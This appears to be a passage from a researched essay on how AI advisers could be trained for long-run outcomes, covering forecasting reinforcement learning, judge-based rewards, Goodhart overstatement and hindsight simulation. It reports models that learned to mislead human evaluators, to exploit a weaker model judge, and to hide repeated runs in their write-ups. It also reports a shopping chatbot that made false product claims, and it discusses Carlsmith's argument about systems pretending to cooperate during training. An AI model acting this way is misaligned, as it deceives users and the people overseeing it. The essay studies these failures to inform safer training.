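The ministry may get its advice from an AI system instead of a human adviser. The system's developers face the problem of an unknown long-run outcome earlier than the ministry does, because they need a score for each piece of advice before training ends.

### Output, score, update

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The system produces an output, a person or a program gives the output a score, and the training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the system makes several attempts at the same question, and the software compares each attempt's score with the group average:

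$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

$R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average score. The software makes every word of that attempt, including the reasoning that led to the answer, a little more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, treats the origin of the score separately from the update. The subtraction works equally well whether the scores come from a proof checker or a tired reviewer. So anything the system learns about long-run benefit from this process must come through $R$.

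### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to score. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim that, roughly, a wave can focus very intensely only for a short time. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that the proof covers every spatial dimension. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's statement, the proof dates from 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

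A proof checker often takes only minutes, and persuasive prose doesn't affect its result. A developer can score accepted proofs 1 and rejected proofs 0, and repeat this process thousands of times a day.

Even checking a formal proof takes a little judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the version written in Lean, for a computer to check, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the question mathematicians were asking. But that person can compare the two texts directly, and a colleague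 can repeat the comparison.

### Forecasts that come due within weeks

A forecast takes longer to score than a proof. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. For each question, they gave the model only news published by a fixed date and asked for the probability that a certain event would happen within a set period after it, ranging from days to several weeks. A second model then searched later news to decide whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes could add noise but not favour a particular style of answer.

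The score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, answers 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens. The scores are −1.61, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.11, which average −0.73. The update depends on $A$, each score minus that average, so it strengthens the reasoning behind the 90% answer ($A = +0.62$), weakens the reasoning behind the 20% answer ($A = -0.88$), and barely changes the reasoning behind the 50% answer.

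That may be the wrong lesson, since 20% could have been a sensible forecast for a surprising event. Xu (2026) warns in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model on one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises that outcome. To fix this, developers rely on large numbers of questions. Over thousands of them, a model that says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time will lose more than it gains.

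Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with forecast dates after the training period. Its Brier score was 0.179, down from 0.247 before training. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that and had plenty of room to improve. Still, the trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored only 0.239, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

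As in a backtest, the researchers asked about events that had already happened, but after the model's training text ended. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the same method to make about 52,000 questions from old news articles, because waiting for real events is "too slow as a feedback loop".

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained a forecasting model on outcomes that took only a day to arrive. Each evening their system collected questions due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F, and stored the model's forecasts. The following evening it looked up the answers, scored the forecasts and updated the model. Forecasts generally improved over eight days. On average, 36% of the questions had no answer available when the system checked, and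 it discarded them.

Other groups have had similar success. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a forerunner of *Future-as-Label*, reported that a small model could match OpenAI's o1 at forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training an open model on about 10,000 questions, which raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The trained model scored marginally higher than the best general-purpose models in the comparison. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had a model do its own web searches during training. It learned to search less often and matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost.

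Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had the model forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled and scored all of those forecasts against the one result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 scored forecasts. The benefit over training on a single date per event was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

They also showed that a developer can spoil a good outcome signal. GRPO in its original form divides $A_i$ by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the attempts cluster around 80%. Under a Brier reward, the attempts' scores are then about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread reduces the relative influence of the cases where it doesn't happen. The update pushes the forecasts towards roughly 94%. In their experiments, models trained with the division became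 overconfident, although they picked the most likely outcome about as often as before.

### Advice about the year 2100

If the pandemic memo went through the same loop, the system would write it, and the software would store it and look for a score. In a system like Han's, the question would have no answer the following evening, so the software would treat the memo like the other 36%.

Waiting longer for outcomes would not help much. Han and colleagues mention longer delays as a problem for future work. If their method waited a month or a year, many of the questions they discarded could be used, but not the question of whether advice improves the long-run future. A developer who trains only on outcomes therefore gets no score for long-run advice, and the system learns to forecast from questions about temperatures and elections. If the developer wants the memo to count in training, a judge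 has to supply $R$.

### How a guess spreads to earlier estimates

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of coping with delay. A program learning chess does not have to treat every move as a mystery until the game ends. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how good each position $s$ is, and after each move it revises that estimate using the next one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $r$ is any reward that arrives at once, $s'$ is the next position, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In practice the software moves $V(s)$ only part of the way at each update. The program can correct one estimate with another because games end in wins and losses, which correct the estimates for the final positions. Those estimates then correct the ones before them, and over many games the corrections reach the opening.

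Suppose a developer applies this to the monitoring programme, using made-up point values for benefit and $\gamma = 1$. Funding the programme subtracts 1 point. Its first year brings 2 points of measurable benefit, such as smaller flu outbreaks. Nobody can measure the benefit over the rest of the century, so a judge estimates it at 50 points.

| | Value of funding | Value of the first year onwards | Value of the rest of the century |
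|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50 (judge's guess) |
| After one pass | −1 | 52 | 50 |
| After two passes | 51 | 52 | 50 |
| After a thousand passes | 51 | 52 | 50 |
| One pass after a real result of 5 replaces the guess | 51 | 7 | 5 |
| One pass later | 6 | 7 | 5 |

From the second pass on, every value equals the reward plus the next value, so the software has no error left to correct. But measured results contribute only 1 of the 51 points, and the judge contributes the other 50. If the judge had said −5, the value of funding would have been −4, so the judge alone decides whether the programme looks worth paying for. The last two rows show how quickly a real result would correct the estimates, but the developer can never fill them in.

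If the judge's guess is wrong by $e$, the estimate $k$ steps earlier is wrong by $\gamma^k e$. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces this error, but only by giving the future less weight. At $\gamma = 0.97$ per year, a benefit 75 years away keeps about a tenth of its weight, so a developer who reduces the judge's influence this way is mostly no longer training for long-run benefit.

GRPO doesn't use value estimates. It applies the judge's score for the memo directly to every word, and no later result corrects that score either.

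### The argument that judgement is unavoidable

In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) argues that no training process can directly punish a system for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because a training update can depend only on what has already happened. For the same reason, if people want to use a system this decade, its training cannot directly punish it for ignoring the state of the world in 2100.

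The score for the pandemic memo must therefore depend on things that exist during training, such as the memo, the published evidence and people's opinions of both. A developer could turn these into a number in many ways, for example by rewarding memos that epidemiologists like, memos that propose programmes that find viruses quickly, or long memos. Someone has to choose a score that correlates with a better 2100, and no data from 2100 can guide the choice. The choice has to rest on judgement, meaning a view about how present facts bear on the distant future.

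An automated score still rests on human judgement. Yang and colleagues describe how human supervision has moved from rating individual answers to writing rules and training reward models that rate millions of answers unaided. But someone who writes a rule like "reward faster detection" has already judged that faster detection makes the century safer, and the rule applies that judgement to every memo.

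The easy cases also required judgement. Someone had to compare Lean code with a paper, and a model had to decide from news reports whether an event had occurred. But those judgements concern records that already exist, so a second reader can catch a mistake. Nobody can check a claim about 2100 this way, because no records of that year exist yet.

The resulting advice may still be good, because judges can be right. The argument also does not establish how much judgement a developer needs. Training on short tasks, simulating the century and learning from history might each reduce the amount, and each is worth examining carefully.

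### Training on short tasks

A developer could train the system on questions whose answers will be known within weeks, then ask it about 2100 and hope that the skill carries over. Some of it probably does. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news questions also improved their model's calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, so the habit of stating sensible probabilities seems to carry over between subjects. Their model's forecasts for dates up to 2028 also became more consistent with one another, which is encouraging, although consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

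Research on long tasks gives more reason for doubt. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go, yet lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done when the work takes hours. These tasks are long because they have many steps, whereas the memo may take only one step, followed by 75 years without feedback. The comparison is still useful because the survey counts something as a task only if people can check whether it is complete. Researchers could therefore discover that skill at short tasks had not carried over to long ones, but the same failure in advice about 2100 would go unnoticed.

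Carlsmith considers a more direct use of short training. Suppose a company wants a system that maximises its profit over the next year. It could let the system act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit and repeat, but this would take many years. Instead, the company can watch the system for a short time and reward it according to the company's assessment of whether its behaviour is leading towards long-term profit. This reward does not depend on the next year's actual profit, but the company hopes the system will adopt that profit as its goal anyway.

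Carlsmith leaves open whether this works or only teaches the system to aim for a good assessment. He compares it to working under a supervisor. If she is very good at telling which work will lead to profit, and very hard to fool, an employee does as well by pursuing profit as by trying to impress her. So the method is only as good as the supervisor's judgement, and the developer had hoped to avoid relying on judgement.

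He also expects such assessments to be noisier than real consequences. A reviewer might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. A reward based on what actually happened in the third year would separate the harmful plan from the harmless one. In the ministry's case, a system aiming for fewer pandemics and one aiming for bigger monitoring agencies might write the same memo today and earn the same score. Carlsmith thinks that failing to distinguish such cases raises the risk of giving a system a long-term goal that nobody intended, and with it a motive to pretend to cooperate during training.

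Developers already rely on judgement in a similar way when they train models to avoid distant harms. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb, even one that would not go off for a decade. The developer trains the refusal on short conversations, and a judge connects the help requested to the later harm. That connection is easy to judge because people have seen what bombs do, but nobody has comparable experience of how a monitoring programme affects the chance of civilisation ending.

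Developers might also skip long-term training. Carlsmith suggests that they may build agents from components trained on shorter tasks and instruct them to pursue a long-term goal. No one would then have to score the long-run results, but someone would still have to judge whether the agent is good enough to be trusted with the goal. The forecasting tournament on existential risk shows how hard that judgement is, since participants' accuracy on questions due by 2025 had almost no correlation with their beliefs about 2100.

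### Simulating the century

A simulator would make up for having only one real world to observe. A computer could simulate a century 148,000 times with the programme and 148,000 times without it, and each run would produce a result that the training software could use. Programs learn chess this way, by playing millions of games against themselves.

A chess simulator needs only the rules, though, because the rules fully define the game. Someone writing a pandemic simulator has to make up the rules. Suppose she assumes that laboratories release a dangerous virus twice a century on average, and that one release in 200 ends civilisation. That gives a risk of about 1% per century. If she also assumes that early warning stops one in ten of those disasters, the simulator will show the programme cutting the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If she assumes one in a hundred, it will show a cut of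 about 0.01 points, so a system trained in either simulator learns her assumption about how well early warning works.

Yang and colleagues argue that an artificial environment is useful for training only if it behaves like the real one, and they list errors in such environments among the risks of training with less human supervision. People trust weather simulators because forecasters compare them with the actual weather every day. The person who built the pandemic simulator could test parts of hers too, such as whether simulated flu moves between cities as quickly as real flu did, and this would make her figures for detection time more believable. But she has nothing to compare with the step from a severe outbreak to the end of civilisation, and most of the answer depends on that step. The same problem arises when developers show a judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

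I would not conclude that simulators are worthless for training.

### Learning from history

Unlike the simulator, history provides real long-range outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' method works for any gap between the end of a model's knowledge and the present. That gap is months or a few years for a modern model, but more than a century for a model like TypewriterLM.

For predictions about how the world will be, this seems the most promising of the three routes, since the score comes from events rather than anyone's opinion. But it still provides limited information. A developer could write 10,000 questions about the twentieth century, but the answers to many would depend on the same two world wars. A model could do well by getting a few major developments right, and the next century will have different ones. A judge would again have to decide which lessons carry over.

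Predictions about what an action will achieve are harder, because the historical record does not contain the training label. In the years before 2000, programmers repaired a vast amount of software that stored years as two digits. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been small all along. To train an adviser on this case, a developer has to put a number on the benefit of the repairs, which depends on what would have happened without them. Programmes that aim to prevent something, including the ministry's, nearly always have this problem.

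### What a model judge can and cannot add

If a judge has to supply the score, the choice between a human and a model matters. Human judges are slow and expensive, and Yang and colleagues note that the cost rises as the systems' reasoning gets longer. On problems near the limit of expert ability, people may need a model's help even to find the errors. A model judge can quickly read every published study of sewage monitoring, then rate 10,000 memos by the same standard. It may well detect a misread confidence interval or the omission of the one trial that matters. On this kind of work, a model judge may already be better than a ministry's reviewers.

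However, as Turtel and colleagues point out, a model judge derives its rewards from re-evaluating information that the forecaster already had. The model that settled their news questions had read later articles, so its verdict brought in something new. The point has a simple mathematical form. Let $Y$ be the outcome in 2100, $E$ all the evidence available today, and $J$ a score that a judge works out from $E$. Then

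$$P(Y \mid E, J) = P(Y \mid E).$$

A good judge can help real forecasters because they haven't drawn every correct conclusion from the evidence. Someone who had would learn nothing about 2100 from the judge's score. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts: the relevant evidence she failed to find, and her failure to turn what she found into the right probability. A judge can help with both. Neither part includes the uncertainty that would remain if she had read everything and reasoned perfectly, which may be most of the uncertainty in a claim about the next century.

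Training on outcomes can also give a model a better sense of how likely events are and how much a given piece of news should count. To find the source of their model's improvement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it had collected before and after training, and had several models make forecasts from each collection. The articles collected after training improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, and it kept a lead of 0.035 when neither had any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from what the model had learned about forecasting from thousands of outcomes, rather than from better articles.

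A judge of claims about next month's news can have the same sense if she has followed enough news. But no human or model judge has acquired it for claims about the next century by seeing how such claims turned out. Her experience with shorter periods is of some use, but she has to guess how much it helps at 75 years.

Nor can a developer make up for this by hiring more judges. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judges has an error variance of

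$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a thousand judges are hardly better than ten, because half of the variance is common to all of them. Model judges probably share many errors, since developers train them on much the same text. Thinking Machines' post reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. Human judges share many errors too, but a panel of both people and models probably shares fewer.

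People also have a claim to decide some questions that reading cannot settle, such as how much privacy to give up for a safer century. A model judge will answer such a question if asked, but its answer comes from its earlier training, and so from the preferences of whoever trained it. The ministry can sensibly let a model look for mistakes in the memo, but it should treat the model's score for the year 2100 as one more forecast.

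## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy a judge?

Suppose the ministry's system drafts 100 proposals for making the century safer, a judge scores each one, and the ministry funds the proposal with the highest score. Even if the judge is honest and on average neither too generous nor too harsh, the winning score will be far too high.

### The best of 100

Let $V$ be a proposal's true value, measured so that the average proposal is worth 0, and let $E$ be the judge's error, which also averages 0. The judge's score is $S = V + E$. Assume that $V$ has a variance of 1 and $E$ a variance of 4, that both follow the normal curve, that the error has nothing to do with the value, and that the proposals are independent of one another. (The two variances are illustrative.) Since value and error are unrelated, their variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation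 of about 2.24. The average true value of proposals with a given score $s$ is then

$$E[V \mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,s=\frac{1}{1+4}\,s=\frac{s}{5}.$$

So a proposal that scores 5 is worth 1 on average. It could be worth 5, but only about one proposal in 3.5 million is that good. It is much more likely that the proposal is fairly good and an error raised its score.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6, and the winning proposal is worth about a fifth of that, or 1.1. A judge who made no errors would have picked a proposal worth about 2.5.

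| Proposals to choose from | Winning score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Funding the winner is still the right choice, because no other proposal has a higher expected value. The ministry would make a mistake only if it believed the figure of 5.6 and, for example, closed a vaccine programme worth 3 to fund the winner.

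Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. The calculation shows how this can happen without anybody cheating. The judge's score would be right on average if the ministry picked a proposal at random, but it is too high on average when the ministry picks by score, because a high score is partly a sign of a large error in the proposal's favour. This overstatement grows with the number of proposals the ministry has to choose from.

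Hiring more judges helps a little. If ten judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores cuts the error variance from 4 to 2.2, and the winner is then worth 1.4. Dividing every score by five would correct the overstatement without changing which proposal wins, but the ministry could learn that five is right only by comparing old scores with results.

### When more selection makes things worse

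In the table, the winner's true value keeps rising, though slowly. This depends on the judge's errors following a normal curve and being unrelated to value. Suppose instead that one proposal in 100 contains a made-up statistic that adds 10 points to its score, and that these proposals are worth 1 point less than the others on average. The winner of ten proposals is still worth about 0.5, since most batches of ten contain no such proposal. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten. The best of them scores about 12, far above any proposal without a made-up statistic, but is worth about −0.3, which is less than the ministry would get on average by drawing lots.

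Training a system on a judge's scores changes which proposals it writes. If the judge gives a high score to a proposal with a made-up statistic, training makes such statistics more common, and after enough rounds most proposals may contain one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on human evaluators. The study used two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. It chose these tasks because they have known right answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work more often, by 6 to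 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more correct.

To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a second reward model, which learned from general user preferences, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%. Less time spent checking doesn't explain these increases, because the evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

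When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the work improved, and evaluators missed the remaining mistakes far less often. The original reward therefore probably caused the worse results. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

### Model judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with more capable systems at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

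At first, the model's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, above the 66.7% that the judge scored when it tried to solve the problems itself. So a system can become better than the judge that trains it. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write text that earned higher scores from the judge without improving the maths, and the judge's checks shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500. By comparison, a model trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3%.

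A developer who could see both curves would stop at the peak. Without the right answers, she sees only the rising reward and can't tell when the peak has passed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. On checkable tasks, judges' assessments trained models about as well as true labels did, until long training led the models to exploit the assessments. Stopping early or mixing in a few true labels reduced the problem. For advice about 2100, a developer has no true labels to mix in and would have to guess when to stop.

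Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while each maths problem needs its own solution. This seems a serious worry for anyone who hopes to train an adviser on short-term questions and then ask it about the next century, because what the adviser learned about pleasing judges could carry over better than what it learned about forecasting.

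Better judging can reduce the damage. Kenton and colleagues had the model play two roles, one writing a solution and the other criticising it. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solution lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. They had to cap the length of critiques because long ones won almost every time in early trials, and they don't know whether the method works on questions without checkable answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that was shown proposed answers approved 71.9% of the incorrect ones. Stronger judges and panels of judges had not solved the problem, but making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the figure to 1.2%.

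The second remedy works only if the judge can work out the answer. A judge of the pandemic memo can write down its own estimate of the programme's benefit before reading the memo. This is probably worth doing, because the memo's confident tone then can't influence the estimate. But if the judge's estimate for 2100 differs from the memo's, the difference doesn't show which is wrong.

### Research that no program can mark

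Maths problems are an imperfect stand-in for long-run advice because someone always knows the answer. AI research is somewhat closer, because a good paper requires choosing what to test and deciding what the results mean, and experts have to judge whether it succeeded.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

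Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good-looking result, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. This is like the best-of-100 calculation, but with no true value in the scores. If a method does nothing and each run's score varies by chance, the best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Owen and Bye could remove the repeats from the results because they had the records of every run, but a judge who read only the write-up would have had no reason to suspect them.

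In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

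Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents tended to abandon their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft either, but it was milder than the human reviewers and mostly returned a "Weak Reject". The agents responded to its criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the research. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. One of these recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight in their final reports. Relying on the most lenient of several judges raises the score in the same way as relying on the luckiest of several runs.

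The study covered only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. Neither this study nor Epoch's involved training a system to satisfy a judge, so they can't show that such training causes overstatement. They do show that in 2026 a polished account of open-ended work could differ substantially from the work itself, and that people needed the underlying records or months of experience with the question to notice the difference.

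### Showing the judge what happened

All of these judges rated the work before seeing its results. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried showing judges a simulated result before they gave their ratings.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer who was choosing between three products, such as televisions. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. The chatbot could see a table with each product's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the features and had to ask about them. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing.

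Liang and colleagues calculated how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. If two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the other.

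The training signal came from the simulated customer, who visited two shops and said which one had served her better. In the ordinary version, she answered right after the conversation and her decision. In the hindsight version, she first learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and used them to train small chatbots with two standard methods. PPO uses a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, and DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The table shows the results for one chatbot, Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

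| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no outcome scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the one feature they had asked for. Yet their satisfaction was near the top of the scale. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table didn't give that television's resolution. The customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which had 8K resolution.

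With hindsight, the customers were less satisfied but better off. Their average utility was still low, at 0.18 on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and always finding the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

Liang and colleagues ran similar experiments with chatbots that recommended restaurants to diners and online courses to students. Training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility. The effects of training the shopping chatbots also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up statements, where higher scores are better, a Llama 3 8B model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

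The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something also said whether they would keep or return it, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
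|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that looked only at those would have found no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

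The human study was limited to ten scenarios. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read answers that the researchers had generated beforehand, and did not actually receive a television. Still, the differences are large, and real people reacted much as the simulated customers had.

### Why a poor simulator can still help

The weaker simulator in the first table was the chatbot's own underlying model. It predicted results less accurately than the large one, but customers' utility was still 0.12 instead of −0.71. Liang and colleagues explain this in terms of which parts of the rating the chatbot can influence.

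A customer who rates the service straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and her guess depends on what the chatbot has just told her. If it claims that a television has 8K resolution, she expects a sharp picture and gives a high rating. Training therefore rewards the claim whether or not it is true. In the hindsight version, the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot's words can still affect which television the customer buys, as advice should, but they can't affect the simulator's later output about that television, so training no longer rewards a false claim about 8K resolution.

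The simulator may be wrong about some televisions, but its errors don't depend on how the chatbot describes the televisions, so the chatbot gains nothing by describing them falsely.

This remedy has a gap because the customer in the hindsight version learned only about the product she had bought. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case of their method. Simulating the results of every option can close the gap, and this was easy in the shopping task because the table listed all the options.

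### Simulating a century for the judge

None of these experiments concerns an outcome decades away. The maths problems had answers before training began, and Liang's customers learned their results within minutes. Any claim that hindsight simulation would help with the pandemic memo therefore rests on argument rather than on these experiments.

Part of the benefit should carry over. Suppose a developer simulates the century after the ministry follows each memo's advice, and shows the judge the simulated world of 2100 before asking for a score. A crisp argument or an invented statistic in the memo would not change how many people survive in the simulation, so two memos that recommend the same programme would get about the same score, however well or badly the system had written them. That would remove an incentive to polish arguments and invent statistics, which the experiments suggest is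 strong.

However, the simulator still makes mistakes, which now distort the scores of programmes rather than wording. If it exaggerates what early detection can do, every memo that recommends monitoring will score too high. The system can gain from this without deceiving anyone, simply by trying many programmes and repeating whichever ones score well. This is the best-of-100 problem again, with the simulator's errors in place of the judge's.

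How much the ministry gains depends on where the judge's errors come from. The first calculation used an error variance of 4. If 3 of that comes from the memos' wording and 1 from mistaken beliefs about the century, a simulator that removes the wording errors but has beliefs as mistaken as the judge's raises the value of the winner among 100 proposals from 1.1 to 1.8. If only 1 comes from the wording and 3 from the beliefs, the winner is worth about 1.25, which is hardly an improvement. In the shopping task, the wording probably caused nearly all of the error, since the facts were in a table. For the year 2100, mistaken beliefs about the century probably cause more of the error than wording does, though nobody can measure the split without outcomes.

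Liang and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who sees further ahead comes closer to the choice she would make if she could see everything. Their bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of steps she sees and $\gamma$ again sets how much later steps count. At 0.97 per year, ten years of hindsight leave out about 72% of the total weight, and 75 years leave out about 10%. The proof bounds only the error from the years she doesn't see, and assumes that what she does see is right. A developer could respond to this result by extending the simulation from ten years to 75, but that would replace missing years with simulated ones that nobody has been able to test.

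Errors in the shopping simulator were also easy to fix, because a researcher who suspected one could check the table. Someone who builds a simulator of the next century can correct its predictions for the first few years against what actually happens, but this will improve its later predictions only if its errors about 2100 have the same causes as its errors about next year.

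## Can judging the reasoning replace judging the result?

A simulated result for 2100 is still a guess, but anyone at the ministry can read the adviser's reasoning today. The ministry could judge how well the adviser has thought about the programme instead of trying to establish how it will turn out. Judging the reasoning can make sense even when results are available, because a single result is often a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

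### Good decisions that turn out badly

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge a doctor's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

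This is outcome bias, judging a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the result should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the result, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

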